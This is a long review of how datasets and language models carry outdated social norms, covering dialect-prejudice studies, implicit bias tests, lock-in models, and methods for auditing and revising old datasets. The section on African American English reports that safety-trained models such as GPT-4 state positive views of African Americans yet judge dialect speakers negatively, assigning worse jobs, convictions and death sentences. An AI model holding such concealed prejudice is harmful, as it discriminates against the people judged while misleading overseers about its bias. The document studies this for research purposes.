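Adding a year to the prompt to get more current answers made almost no difference in tests by Daryani and colleagues. When they named the year of the newest survey, the models' average distance from that survey changed by less than 0.01 units. Saha and colleagues found that naming a year helped about as often as it hurt, except that naming the older year improved estimates where attitudes had changed most. Daryani and colleagues acknowledge that the models may contain more information about past attitudes than such a simple instruction brings out.

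### Associations with African American English

Direct questions can miss prejudices that a model has learned not to state. In *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality*, Hofmann, Kalluri and colleagues (2024) looked for such prejudices without mentioning race. They adapted a method from language research in which people hear recordings in two dialects and judge the speakers.

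Researchers gave models short texts in African American English, a dialect associated with the descendants of enslaved people in the United States, and in standard American English. Some pairs of texts had the same meaning, such as "I be so happy" and "I am so happy". The model had to predict an adjective describing the writer. If it gave "lazy" a probability of 2 percent after the African American English text and 1 percent after the standard one, it associated laziness with the dialect. The researchers tested 12 versions of five models, from GPT-2 to GPT-4.

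Psychologists asked Americans to choose adjectives for African Americans in studies published in 1933, 1951, 1969 and 2012. Hofmann and colleagues scored how highly each study's adjectives placed in language models' rankings. A random ranking would score about 0.16 on average. The models' associations with African American English agreed most with the 1933 study. Agreement fell with each later study and was close to chance for 2012. When the researchers asked the models about African Americans by name, the trend reversed, and the answers agreed most with the 2012 study.

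| | Top five adjectives |
|---|---|
| People, 1933 | lazy, ignorant, musical, religious, stupid |
| People, 2012 | loud, loyal, musical, religious, aggressive |
| GPT-4, asked about African Americans | passionate, intelligent, ambitious, artistic, brilliant |
| GPT-4, judging from dialect | suspicious, aggressive, loud, rude, ignorant |

The contrast was strongest in GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, whose developers had used human feedback in post-training. Their top five adjectives for African Americans were all positive, while their top five for speakers of the dialect were all negative. Hofmann and colleagues conclude that this training hid the prejudice without removing it. In hypothetical decisions, models were also more likely to give speakers of the dialect less prestigious jobs, convict them of crimes and sentence them to death.

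The results are good evidence that the models are prejudiced, but weaker evidence that the prejudice dates from earlier years. Among the top five adjectives, GPT-2, RoBERTa and T5 each shared three with the 1933 list and none with the 2012 list. GPT-4 shared only "ignorant" with the 1933 list, but "loud" and "aggressive" with the 2012 list. The resemblance to 1933 seems clearest in the oldest models, although the top five adjectives are only part of the result, since the researchers scored whole rankings and averaged over models.

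The comparison also involves two different questions, because the psychologists asked people about a racial group, while the models judged people by how they wrote. Americans still judge speakers of African American English harshly. In a 2022 experiment that Hofmann and colleagues cite, listeners found a speaker giving an alibi less trustworthy and more criminal when he used the dialect. People in 1933 may have been willing to say openly what many people now reveal only indirectly. In that case, a model could learn the prejudice from recent text and still match the 1933 study best, because that study has the most negative answers. The models' associations were more negative than those of 1933, so they did not reproduce the attitudes of any year exactly.

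Hofmann and colleagues found that neither a general bias against dialects nor a general bias against non-standard writing could adequately explain the results. Individual features of African American English, such as "finna" for something about to happen, were enough to produce the stereotypes.

### Indirect tests of newer models

GPT-4 dates from 2023, so these results may not hold for the models people use in 2026. Newer studies have used another indirect method, based on a psychological test in which people sort words into pairs of categories. *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) describes a version in which a model assigns each word on a list to one of two groups. The words come from two categories, and the score is the share of words assigned according to the stereotype in the first category, plus the same share in the second,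 minus 1. If a model assigned 80 percent of career words to men and 70 percent of family words to women, its score would be 0.8 + 0.7 − 1 = 0.5. Assigning words at random would give a score of about 0.

Many models that avoid stating stereotypes still show clear biases on tests of this kind. *Implicit bias in safety-aligned large language models* (Jia, Wen and colleagues, 2026) found such biases in all ten models tested. The bias was strongest for race, with an average score of 0.61, followed by social and economic status at 0.56. Models with stronger biases also made more discriminatory choices in medical decision tasks.

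The evidence on whether reasoning reduces the bias is mixed. Jia and colleagues found that step-by-step reasoning did not significantly reduce it, whereas *Inference-Time Reasoning Selectively Reduces Implicit Social Bias in Large Language Models* reports that reasoning reduced it only in some cases.

Neither result shows that the associations are old, because a bias score alone does not show when an association was common. To date the associations, researchers would need scores from people tested in different years. Daryani and colleagues cite a study with such data, which covers stated and implicit attitudes in 33 countries from 2009 to 2019. Comparing models with the study's implicit results would be fairer than comparing them with the 1933 adjectives, because both the models and the people would have taken indirect tests.

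### Possible sources of the attitudes

None of these studies traces an attitude to a particular old dataset, because the researchers tested only finished models, most of whose training data is not public. A lag of a few years could come as easily from ordinary web pages written over the past two decades as from old benchmarks. The training data may also include published results of the surveys themselves, and people have had longer to write about the older waves.

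Liu and colleagues suggest that post-training makes models more current because the people who rate the models' answers hold present-day views. They also suggest that social media has made recent opinions easier to collect, but they tested neither explanation. Hofmann and colleagues think the gap between what models say about African Americans and how they judge African American English reflects the inconsistent racial attitudes of American society today. If they are right, removing every old dataset from a model's training could still leave much of the prejudice.

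## Which present standard an old dataset should be held to

The usual argument for updating an old dataset has four premises:

1. The dataset contains social conventions that its makers accepted.
2. Some of those conventions have since changed.
3. Systems trained or scored on the dataset follow the old conventions.
4. Systems should follow present conventions.

If all four claims are true, curators should update the dataset. The first two are easy to establish for datasets such as ImageNet and Adult, and the evidence for the third is mixed. These three only describe datasets, people and systems, so even conclusive evidence for them would not show that systems should follow present conventions. That is the fourth claim, and it needs a separate defence. It is also vague, since "present conventions" could mean the law, majority opinion or the views of the people a label describes, and these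 often conflict.

### Value lock

Bender, Gebru and colleagues (2021), in *On the Dangers of Stochastic Parrots*, give one reason for keeping up with social change. Social movements often try to change how people talk about a subject. A language model trained on older text keeps repeating the older language, and so may strengthen the views that a movement is trying to change. Bender and colleagues call this "value-lock". In their example, as the Black Lives Matter movement grew, Wikipedia's editors covered shootings of Black people more fully and quickly, and also wrote and updated articles about earlier shootings. A model trained on a copy of Wikipedia from before the movement would lack these additions and revisions.

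In 2021 Bender and colleagues doubted that even large companies could afford to retrain their models often enough to keep up with changing social norms. Developers now release new models frequently, so this worry applies less to leading models than to benchmark datasets, which usually stay the same when models are retrained. Bender and colleagues also point out that news outlets tend to ignore peaceful protests and report violent ones, so even recent text can misrepresent a movement.

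Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero (2026), in *AI Value Alignment for Evolving Social Norms*, express a similar worry as equations. They imagine a person whose AI assistant learns the person's values from past behaviour and then influences the person in turn. In the simplest version,

dV/dt = α(M − V) + w(E − V)

dM/dt = λ(V − M)

Here V is the person's values, M is the assistant's estimate of them, and E is the set of values that best suits current conditions. The assistant's influence is α, the person learns from society at rate w, and the assistant updates its estimate at rate λ. If E moves at a steady speed v, V ends up behind it by v(α + λ)/(λw). With the simulations' default values (α and λ both 0.1, w 0.05), the person is 40 time steps behind, compared with 20 without an assistant.

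A frozen dataset resembles an assistant that never updates, so λ is zero. With α and w unchanged, the person's values would move only a third as fast as E, and the gap between them would keep growing.

The equations can't show that newer conventions are better, because E is defined as the best set of values. Tomašev and colleagues don't claim this, and they acknowledge that resisting social change is sometimes morally necessary.

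### Feedback between models and users

People also influence models, which learn from what people write. Qiu, He and colleagues (2025), in *The Lock-in Hypothesis*, suggest that this feedback could entrench existing beliefs. In their mathematical model, one AI system and N − 1 people estimate an unknown number. The people combine their own measurements with the AI's reported belief, which the AI has formed from theirs. Neither side allows for this, so they count the same evidence repeatedly. The group becomes confident in a false answer if

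(N − 1)ab > 1

where a is the AI's trust in each person and b is each person's trust in the AI. A value of 1 means trusting the other's belief as much as one's own. With 100 people, values just above 0.1 are enough.

The researchers then simulated 100 people with a small language model, GPT-4.1 Nano. The simulated people started with opinions from a Reddit debating forum on four topics, such as whether population decline is good for future generations. In each round they consulted an "authority", played by the same model, which formed its view by combining theirs. On all four topics their opinions converged near one end of the scale. This is evidence about language models told to consult an authority and trust it to a set degree, and real people may be more stubborn.

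The researchers looked for evidence about real people in WildChat, a record of about 838,000 conversations that 167,000 people had with ChatGPT over a year. They measured the variety of concepts related to morality, politics and religion in users' messages. On their main measure, the trend turned downward at each of three switches to a new GPT version. But over the whole period, variety fell in conversations with GPT-4 and rose in those with GPT-3.5. When they followed the most active users individually, all six measures pointed to a loss of variety after version changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant.

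Qiu and colleagues call this evidence preliminary and are not certain why the drops occurred. A narrower range of concepts in chat messages is also different from a return to older opinions. If the feedback is real, it is a reason to correct old datasets, but the same feedback could lock in today's mistakes as easily as old ones.

The earlier *ProgressGym* (Qiu, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) accepts this point and tries to go beyond present values, arguing that a system that merely follows them tends to reinforce the status quo. The team trained 18 language models on text from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, two for each century, to stand in for people of the time. They then tested whether training methods could keep up with each century's values, anticipate later ones, and avoid locking in old values when the AI and the simulated people influenced each other.

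The project provides little evidence that developers can anticipate moral change. On the test of anticipation, the best score (31.7) came from a method that retrained a model on each century's values in turn, while the best method that extrapolated from past trends scored 31.3. The researchers describe the results as exploratory, and nearly all the historical documents were in English.

The test also gives more credit for resembling later centuries. If there were three centuries and a model matched only one, it would get one point for the first, two for the second and three for the third. Qiu, Zhang and colleagues call their approach neutral about the direction of moral progress, but this score treats later values as better. Opponents of automatic updating reject that assumption, though it is reasonable for the abolition of slavery, the researchers' main example of progress.

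### Objections to following present conventions

Some changes are for the worse. If opposition to army rule fell in a country, for example, updating a dataset of political judgements to match would make its labels more favourable to military government. *Full-Stack Alignment* (2025) acknowledges that guarding against harmful changes in values requires a view about which values are better. To avoid imposing a list of values, it proposes judging whether a change is an improvement from people's own point of view, using theories of how they reflect on their values. A change of mind after learning that a belief about a group was false would probably qualify, while one made under threat would not. The test is sensible, but people on opposite sides of a dispute may each sincerely believe that they have reflected and improved.

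People also disagree within any one period. Bender and colleagues cite research showing that men and women differ significantly in what they consider sexual harassment online, so any single definition will contradict some people's views. Daryani and colleagues cite survey research that found countries' values moving further apart over the past four decades. In one example from Tomašev and colleagues, two groups' circumstances call for values of +1 and −1, but strong pressure to agree moves both groups to 0, which suits neither. A curator who averages two communities' ratings into one label can produce the same result.

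Even a popular update will eventually go out of date, and values sometimes reverse, as they did in several former Soviet states after the economic collapse of the early 1990s. *Why AI Alignment Failure Is Structural* (2026) argues that any fixed choice of morality presents the view of one moment as if it were universal. This is a good argument against calling a revision final, but not for keeping the older version. If 1 percent of a dataset's remaining valid labels became outdated each year, about 18 percent would be outdated after 20 years. Revising the dataset every five years would keep the figure below 5 percent.

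The objection that curators have no mandate is harder to answer. The students who judged ImageNet's words, for example, were not chosen to represent the people those words describe. Denton and colleagues want outsiders to be able to contest such decisions, and warn that openness achieves little if nobody can use it to change anything.

However, leaving a dataset unchanged is also a decision, and its original makers usually had no mandate either. Writing about #MeToo, the movement against sexual harassment, Bender and colleagues similarly argue that building a definition of inappropriate sexual behaviour into a product is political even if developers keep the old definition. The lack of a mandate is therefore a weak reason to keep old labels, but when one contested answer replaces another, it is a strong reason to tell users who chose the new one.

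### What a moral benchmark can measure

LaCroix and Luccioni argue that no benchmark can measure whether a system is ethical. If they are right, updating an old dataset's answers will not help. Besides their arguments about opinion and moral facts, they object to using moral dilemmas as test questions. In a well-known dilemma, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless a bystander diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. Philosophers use such cases to show where moral theories conflict, so the cases are not meant to have a right answer. LaCroix and Luccioni add that a system in the real world will encounter rare situations that no dataset contains, and that its mistakes there could be serious.

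The objection to dilemmas doesn't apply to most of ETHICS, which was designed around clear cases. The argument about rare situations applies to every benchmark, including those for driving and medicine, and shows that a score is incomplete rather than meaningless. But LaCroix and Luccioni are right that a moral score measures agreement with particular people. They suggest claims of the form "Model M aligns with the set of values, V, in context, C".

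A claim based on an old dataset should also include the date of the judgements. A developer could truthfully report that a model agrees with 94 percent of the judgements a group of online workers made in 2020, and that statement would stay true however much opinion changed. If researchers use the dataset only to study those workers' views, describing it accurately matters more than updating it. The case for updating is much stronger when developers use the labels to decide how a system should behave now.

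### Five standards applied to a gender column

Suppose a dataset from 2005 has a "gender identity" column that allows only "male" and "female". A curator could judge the column by current law, majority opinion, professional guidance or the preferences of the people in the dataset. The curator could also keep several sets of labels.

Current law is easy to cite because laws have dates, and legislatures have the mandate that curators lack. But American states have had different rules on recording gender, so the same column could be outdated for people in one state and current for those in another. Rules about official documents also don't determine what researchers should record. The law is a better guide when it regulates the decision a system will make. For example, an American lender may not discriminate by sex, regardless of how many values the gender column allows.

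Majority opinion is easy to measure and is the right standard for a system that has to report what most people think. It is a poor way to choose categories for a minority. If one person in 100 identifies as neither male nor female, the other 99 would decide whether the dataset can describe that person. A small shift in opinion could also reverse the answer, such as support for having only two options falling from 51 to 49 percent.

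The case for asking the people in the dataset is stronger for a column about identity, since they usually know their own gender better than anyone else does. They could choose their own terms or decline to answer, and those content with "male" or "female" would lose nothing. But curators often can't contact the people in an old dataset, and more detail can expose people to harm. Denton and colleagues warn that efforts to collect better data can put vulnerable groups in a "visibility trap". A non-binary person might reasonably prefer not to be listed as non-binary in a table that an employer or the police could search.

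Professional guidance is usually more specific than law. The IEEE's guide, for example, conflicts with a sex or gender column that has only two values. A medical body might instead ask for sex and gender in separate columns, because doctors use a patient's sex to estimate kidney function. A curator should therefore choose guidance from a body whose work resembles the dataset's intended use. The curator should also check who wrote the guidance, because, as LaCroix and Luccioni note, companies that publish AI ethics guidelines have an interest in shaping policy to suit themselves.

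The curator could also keep the original entry, the entry on the person's official documents and the person's own description, each with its source and date. This preserves the disagreement and lets researchers compare results. But a leaderboard needs one answer key and a working system often has to act on one answer, so somebody still has to choose, and a developer could pick whichever set gives the best score. There is also little reason to keep old labels that insult the people in the pictures, as ImageNet's slurs did.

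Self-description works well for gender, because each person can have a different answer, but less well for a word that some members of a group have reclaimed, because one comment can affect many people. The blocklist that C4's makers used included "twink", a slang word for a young gay man, and Bender and colleagues object that such filters remove text in which LGBTQ people write about themselves.

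Suppose 1,000 people judge a friendly comment containing a reclaimed word, and 50 of them belong to the group that reclaimed it. If 70 percent of the outsiders and 40 percent of the members find the comment offensive, 685 people object. The comment is then offensive by majority opinion but acceptable to most of the group. The law probably doesn't cover a friendly comment, and a publisher's guide might tell authors to avoid the word except in quotations, which is little help to someone moderating the group's own forum.

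Separate sets of labels from members and outsiders are more useful here than a single label. The forum's moderator could follow the members' judgements, while a general website could see that most outsiders would object. Neither should assume that the members agree, since 20 of the 50 found the comment offensive.

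## How to audit an old dataset

An audit looks for places where an old dataset departs from a present standard, so the curator has to choose that standard first. The work then falls into eight steps:

1. Establish which version of the dataset people use and where its contents came from.
2. List every category and field with its source.
3. Search the text for contested words, and check the sense and date of each one.
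4. Count which groups appear, and with which roles and objects.
5. Have people label a sample again.
6. Consult the people the dataset describes.
7. Train or score a model with and without the suspect part.
8. Publish the findings.

Few datasets need all eight. A table of loans has little text to search, and a newspaper from 1910 has no labels to check.

### Versions and origins

A datasheet, which the computer scientist Timnit Gebru and colleagues proposed, is the usual record of a dataset's history. As Ciston explains, a datasheet describes what a dataset contains, why and how people collected it, which uses they recommend and what ethical problems it raises. Many old datasets have no datasheet, so an auditor has to reconstruct one.

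In *Addressing "Documentation Debt" in Machine Learning Research*, Bandy and Vincent (2021) audited BookCorpus, a 2014 collection of self-published books that helped train Google's BERT and OpenAI's GPT models. They worked through every question on Gebru's list and added some of their own. The makers had reported 11,038 books, but Bandy and Vincent found only 7,185 unique ones. Six books appeared five times each, so any attitude in them counted five times in training. Romance novels made up 26 percent of the files, and many books carried notices that forbade copying.

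The original BookCorpus files were hard to obtain. Its makers had stopped distributing the dataset, and Bandy and Vincent got the original only through a security flaw in the makers' website. It came in two forms, one split into books and one into sentences, and the book version had 170 million fewer words. Other people had meanwhile built replicas with different books. An audit of a replica may reveal little about models trained on the original, so the audit should record exactly which copy it covers.

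The BookCorpus datasheet is more useful on copying and copyright than on social norms. It mentions possible problems with offensive content and religious balance, but leaves both for later research.

### Categories, fields and their sources

For each category or field, the auditor should record who devised it, when, and which other values people could have chosen. *Situated Data, Situated Systems* (2020) calls this history a "data biography" and gives one for an archive's online catalogue. The archive's staff took some of their terms from the Library of Congress's list of subject headings. That list once used "Jewish Question" where it now uses "Jews", so an old catalogue entry may contain the phrase because a cataloguer followed the standard of the day. The researchers planned to compare the dates of the descriptions with changes in such standards. An auditor could use this comparison to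 find when a convention became fixed, which the definition of an outdated norm requires.

The auditor also has to check how the categories are arranged. *A Task-Level Bias Taxonomy for Historical Image Retrieval* (2026) points out that adding an explanation to a contested term does not change the structure of the vocabulary. A branch that lumps several concepts under one term will still do so. A search for insulting words would also miss a neutral word whose placement is insulting, such as a sexual orientation filed under "sensualist".

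### Contested words

Museums and archives have made some of the most careful lists of contested words. *How Contentious Terms About People and Cultures are Used* (2023) used one such list so the researchers would not have to decide which terms were contentious. They found most of the English and Dutch terms they looked for were still common in public datasets.

*Don't Erase, Inform! Detecting and Contextualizing Harmful Language in Cultural Heritage Collections* (Menis Mastromichalakis, Liartis and colleagues, 2025) describes a newer list of 687 terms in five languages from the EU-funded DE-BIAS project. Each entry explains why people object to the term and how to handle it. The English list includes "queer", once an insult that LGBTQ people have since reclaimed. The Italian list omits it because the word entered Italian recently and has only a positive sense there.

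About a quarter of the terms also have a harmless sense, as "race" does when it means a competition. The project's program therefore finds the listed words, discards any that are part of a name (such as the Italian surname Sordo, which means "deaf"), and uses a language model to check whether the remaining ambiguous words have their contested sense. These two filters raised the share of flagged words that were contested uses from 70 percent to 87 percent, but slowed the program from 15,112 characters a second to 813. At those speeds, the 690 million characters in the team's speed test would take about 13 hours without the filters and about 10 days with them.

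The team chose test passages that already contained listed words, so the test can't measure how many offensive descriptions the program misses. The program produced about 77,000 annotations, roughly one per hundred records, when run on 7.9 million records from Europeana, a website for European museum and archive collections.

The DE-BIAS program flags a word whatever the date of the text, partly because archives often don't know the date. To find outdated norms, an auditor has to add the date and ask what the word meant at the time. People can do this reliably. For *The BD-LSC Dataset* (2026), two annotators separately labelled the senses of words in text from three periods. Their Cohen's kappa, which is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance, was 0.92, 0.89 and 0.86. They had first tested and refined their guidelines on 100 sentences from each period.

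### Groups, roles and objects

A dataset can contain stereotypes even if none of its words are contested, so the auditor also has to count which people appear with which objects and settings. *REVISE* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2020) presents a free program that does this for image datasets. The program showed that in COCO, a widely used collection of photographs, women appeared more often indoors and near furniture and appliances, while men appeared more often outdoors with vehicles and sports equipment. Men filled an average of 27 percent of the picture, compared with 14 percent for women.

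Counting objects alone can miss a difference in roles. In another collection, OpenImages, men and women appeared with organs (the musical instrument) at similar rates, but the men were usually playing and the women were often just nearby. REVISE detects this with an estimate of the real distance between a person and an object:

distance = (gap between their centres in the picture) / √(person's area × object's area)

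The division corrects for distant things looking small. Suppose a player and an organ each fill a quarter of the picture, with their centres 0.2 apart. The scaled distance is 0.2/0.25 = 0.8. If a bystander fills 4 percent of the picture and is 0.3 from the same organ, the scaled distance is 0.3/0.1 = 3.

These counts depend on the labels for people, which may contain assumptions. In OpenImages, when people were too small for anyone to tell their gender, annotators still labelled them male 69 percent of the time. The counts also can't show whether an association is outdated. Wang and colleagues leave that judgement to the user, and point out that men and women still have unequal roles, so equal numbers are not obviously the right target. An auditor could check whether an association is outdated by running the same counts on new pictures collected in the same way.

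For large collections without labels, Díaz and colleagues propose asking who is in the data, what else is in it, and how the two are related. They tried this on C4, the collection of web pages from 2019. They found about 110,000 occurrences of terms for old age, and the words most associated with them included "dementia" and "degeneration". The results depend on the search terms, and lists of these terms go out of date. Díaz and colleagues cite research suggesting that a list of disability terms written today would differ from one written 30 years ago. An auditor searching old text therefore needs the old terms as well as the current ones.

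Recent audits of image datasets use models to supply the missing labels. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* labeled about 200 million people this way, and two human annotators checked a sample of 648 images. On race and ethnicity, the classifier agreed with the annotators about as well as they agreed with each other, with an average kappa of 0.64 compared to 0.65. A better classifier would hardly help, because people often disagree about a stranger's race when judging from a picture.

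### Labelling a sample again

Re-annotation, in which new annotators label old examples, is the most direct way to test whether a dataset's judgements still hold. The results are easy to misread because labels vary even when no norm has changed. For *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this* (2026), two annotators labelled turns of phrase in research papers and were shown 80 of the items again without warning. One annotator repeated their first label on 61 of them and the other on 67.

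An auditor therefore needs at least two current panels, so that the disagreement between them can serve as a measure of noise. Suppose two panels label 1,000 old website comments as offensive or acceptable, with these invented results:

| Labels compared | Same | Different |
|---|---|---|
| Old labels and a current panel | 82% | 18% |
| Two current panels | 90% | 10% |

If the old labels differ from a current panel's on 18 percent of comments, and two panels from the same year differ on 10 percent, then only about 8 of the 18 points can reflect changed norms. This assumes that the old annotators were as reliable as the current ones, so their labels would have differed from the current panel's on about 10 percent of comments even if norms had stayed the same. With 1,000 comments, the margin of error on the 8-point excess is about 3 points either way. With 100 comments, it would be almost 10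 points, and the whole excess could be chance.

The share of comments whose accepted label has changed may be slightly more than 8 percent, because a random error sometimes hides a change by making the old and new labels match. If there are two possible labels and all panels make random errors at the same rate, the share is

c = (D − N) / (1 − 2N)

Here D is the disagreement between old and current labels, and N is the disagreement between the current panels. In the example, c = (0.18 − 0.10) / (1 − 0.20) = 0.10, or 10 percent of the comments.

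The calculation fails if the old annotators were less careful than the current ones. If each current panel mislabels about 5 percent of comments, that would account for their disagreeing on 10 percent. If the old annotators mislabeled 14 percent, the old and new labels would match 82 percent of the time even if norms had not changed.

Different instructions can also produce an excess. *Introducing TrGLUE and SentiTurca* (2025) describes a Turkish test of offensive language whose annotators often marked an offensive text as neutral if they agreed with it. After the researchers rewrote the guidelines, annotator agreement rose from 61.2 to 91.2 on a scale where 100 is perfect. For *WhoSaidIt* (2026), researchers had the same texts relabelled under refined guidelines. The new labels mostly matched the old ones for "elderly" but often differed for "child" and "serious". The sample consisted of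 texts that had caused disagreement, so the labels on ordinary texts would probably have changed less.

To separate the effect of the instructions from the effect of changed norms, the auditor can give the original instructions to one current panel and new instructions to another. If the panel with the original instructions matches the old labels almost 90 percent of the time, the instructions explain most of the excess.

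The choice of annotators can have the same effect, for example when Central Europeans relabel examples that North Americans and Britons first judged. Matching the original pool is difficult because, as *A Taxonomy of Rater Disagreements* (2023) warns, online work platforms can't stop people from misrepresenting who they are, including which country they live in. Asking the original annotators again would avoid this problem, but few old datasets record who they were.

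Agreement can also vary with when annotators work. In *Temporal Simultaneity Predicts Annotation Quality in Sentiment Corpora*, Abdulmumin, Matloga and colleagues (2026) studied three native speakers who labelled 3,565 tweets in Setswana, a language of southern Africa. Kappa was 0.98 when the annotators labelled a tweet within a minute of each other and 0.65 when they labelled it more than a day apart. The cause is unclear. But if two current panels work side by side on the same afternoon, they may agree unusually often, which would make N too low and exaggerate the change in norms.

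### Language models as auditors

A language model can label far more text than people can, and researchers already use models to choose what people should review. *Digital Guardians* (2025) used GPT-4o to check about 1,600 reader comments from German newspapers and selected 314, about a fifth, where the model disagreed with the existing label. Three people relabelled those comments blind and confirmed the model's answer in about 64 percent of cases. The share of comments labelled as hate speech rose from 20.7 to 25.2 percent.

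Reviewing only the items on which a model disagrees with the old label misses every case in which both are wrong in the same way. This is a serious weakness in a search for outdated norms, because the model may have learned the convention that the auditor is looking for. People should therefore also review a random sample of the items on which the model and the old label agree.

Models are less reliable on old text. Franzese and colleagues warn that they tend to treat a word that is offensive now as if it had always been offensive. In *Toxicity of the Commons*, Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024) tried an existing toxicity classifier on scanned historical documents. The classifier gave higher scores to text with many capital letters and reacted to ordinary words such as "fear" and "army".

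Newer models also misread old text. In a June 2026 test in *How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history*, GPT-5.5 labelled emotions in 200 paragraphs from seventeenth-century English books. Its accuracy averaged 94 percent, but its F1 score was only 0.69, and 0.60 for irony. Accuracy is misleading when the target category is rare, as high-earning women are in the Adult dataset. Irony matters to an auditor because a satirist may repeat a prejudice word for word to mock it.

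Errors can also vary with the date of the text. *Who Warmed the Archives?* (2026) tested how well models could extract information about the climate from centuries-old documents. Models from six families gave warmer readings for more recent text, and removing explicit dates hardly changed the pattern. An auditor who uses a model to compare prejudice in different decades could similarly mistake a trend in the model's errors for a trend in the text. Telling the model to answer as someone from the period is unlikely to solve this, judging by the results in *Can Language Models Represent the Past without Anachronism?*

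People should therefore make the final decision on irony, quotations, words that have changed their meaning and badly scanned passages. They should also read a random sample, which allows the auditor to correct the model's totals:

corrected share = model's share in the unread text − (model's share in the sample − experts' share in the sample)

In a hypothetical audit, a model flags 6 percent of the unread passages as prejudiced. In the sample, the model flags 7 percent and the experts flag 4 percent, so the model overstates the share by 3 points. Subtracting those 3 points from 6 percent gives a corrected estimate of 3 percent for the unread passages. The correction works only if the sample is random, and it adjusts the overall share without identifying which unread passages the model got wrong.

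*How to deal with machine learning bias in economic history* applies a related method to tax records from Stockholm in 1920. A program guessed taxpayers' gender from their names and was right 81 percent of the time, but its guesses gave a pay gap between men and women of 0.71 on a logarithmic scale, when the true figure was 0.82. Correcting the estimate with the recorded gender of 326 of the 3,271 taxpayers raised it to 0.81.

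### Consultation, cost and harm

The people a dataset describes may notice faults that word lists and counts can't detect, such as missing facts. More than 60 community members and allies took part in 12 DE-BIAS sessions, including sessions in German with Jewish participants and in English and Italian with LGBTQ participants. They pointed out that catalogues often omit facts such as a person's same-sex relationship.

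Present-day members of a group may also object to words that people in the records used for themselves. In *Investigating the Capabilities and Limitations of Machine Learning for Identifying Bias* (2025), a heritage professional recalled a record in which someone called themselves a "Highland traveler", a term now considered derogatory. Another professional said that trans people in the past described themselves with words that now offend, and wanted to keep those words as part of trans history. An auditor should therefore note whether a contested word is the person's own description or someone else's.

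Consultation takes money and time. DE-BIAS paid some individual participants €200 to €300 and workshop organisers €750 to €800, and in one case budgeted €4,320 for a community liaison over six months. Herlt and Rose (2025) warn in *DE-BIAS project supports more inclusive and diverse cultural heritage* against underestimating the effort of building trust. Re-annotation can be cheaper. If six people, in two panels of three, each label the same 1,000 comments at 30 seconds per comment, the labelling takes 50 hours in total, not counting recruitment and training.

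The work can also distress annotators, who may have to read hundreds of insults. Menis Mastromichalakis and colleagues gave participants content warnings and an introductory session, and let them withdraw at any time. Auditors face a particular difficulty because the people best placed to judge an insult are often its targets. Removing duplicates and then sampling only as many examples as the question requires would reduce what annotators have to read.

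### Models with and without the suspect part

The most direct way to test whether an outdated norm affects a model is to train two otherwise identical models, one with the suspect data and one without, much as Steed and colleagues did with comments containing identity terms.

For a fair comparison, the auditor should remove the same number of randomly chosen examples from the other model's data, because training on less data can itself change a model. They should also train each version several times, because two models trained on identical data can differ by chance.

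This is practical for a small classifier, but Díaz and colleagues note that the cost of training large models limits such experiments. *Person-Centric Annotations of LAION-400M* instead compares counts in the data with the bias of trained models. This is cheaper, but it can't rule out that something else causes both.

A test set is much easier to check because the auditor doesn't have to train a model. The auditor can score existing models with all the labels, then again without the disputed ones. If the models stay in the same order, the disputed labels have not affected the ranking.

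### Publishing the findings

The published audit should name the version examined and the standard applied, and include the word lists, both sets of instructions, a description of the panels and each annotator's labels. Other researchers need those labels to recalculate the noise. The guidelines from both rounds of the Turkish test are published, so other researchers can see what changed.

Some audit results need more protection. The researchers who labelled LAION-400M by gender and race release those labels only on request, because the labels describe identifiable people and may be wrong. The audit should also include a date, since its word lists and panels' judgements will become outdated too.

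## How to revise, replace or withdraw an old dataset

A curator whose audit has found an outdated norm can choose among six remedies, or combine several of them:

| Remedy | What it fixes | Main cost | What it leaves behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| Add a warning | Users' ignorance of the problem | A few hours' work | All the data, and users who never see the warning |
| Delete categories or items | New copies of the dataset | New scores no longer match old ones | Older copies, and pictures that also have another label |
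| Relabel | Outdated answers | Annotators' time | The old categories, unless those change too |
| Keep old and new labels together | Outdated answers, without losing the history | A more complicated file | The choice of which label to use |
| Build a replacement | Sources, categories and consent, all at once | Usually the most money and time | The old dataset and its users |
| Withdraw | Official distribution | Harder audits and repeat experiments | Copies, derivative datasets and trained models |

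San Joaquin, Gipiškis and colleagues (2025), in *Deprecating Benchmarks*, distinguish between retiring a whole benchmark and retiring only its faulty parts. They list seven reasons for doing either. Most are technical, such as test questions leaking into training data, but one is "semantic drift", which includes changes in social conventions. They recommend repairing a benchmark if its questions have leaked or its sample is skewed, and usually retiring it if its task or basic assumptions no longer make sense.

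The same distinction seems to work for semantic drift, though they don't say which remedy suits it. If 40 of 1,000 comments have outdated labels, a curator can relabel them, but new labels won't help if the task itself is the problem, as with recognising snobs from photographs.

### Warnings and deletions

A warning is easy to add but also easy to miss. Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), a 2007 collection of news photographs, became a standard test of face recognition. In 2019 a notice appeared on its website against using the dataset to conclude that a program is suitable for commercial purposes, partly because it included too few people from many groups. Peng, Mathur and Narayanan (2021), in *Mitigating Dataset Harms Requires Stewardship*, nevertheless found four companies advertising their LFW results, one claiming 99.88 percent accuracy. The notice has no legal force, and a customer who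 sees the advertisement may never visit the dataset's website. A warning that appears whenever someone loads the data, like Fairlearn's for Boston Housing, is harder to overlook.

Deleting material protects new users even if they don't read the documentation, but it can also change a dataset in unintended ways. MS-Celeb-1M, a Microsoft collection of about 10 million pictures of supposed celebrities, had so many wrong labels that other researchers made at least five "cleaned" versions. Peng and colleagues point out that cleaning often removes many pictures, and may remove more from one demographic group than another. A curator should therefore count the examples from each group before and after a deletion.

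Some changes do little harm to a dataset's usefulness. In 2022 ImageNet's curators released a version of the 1,000-category set with blurred faces, after finding 562,626 faces in about 17 percent of its pictures. Luccioni and Crawford report that the blurring reduced object recognition accuracy only marginally.

### Old and current terms together

Archivists often have to describe records whose titles contain words they would no longer use. The NYC Municipal Archives keeps the original title and adds a current term in brackets, as in "Employment-Physical Handicap [Physical Disability]". According to its *NYC Commission on Human Rights, project update*, replacing the old words entirely would erase evidence of past harm and make the records harder to research.

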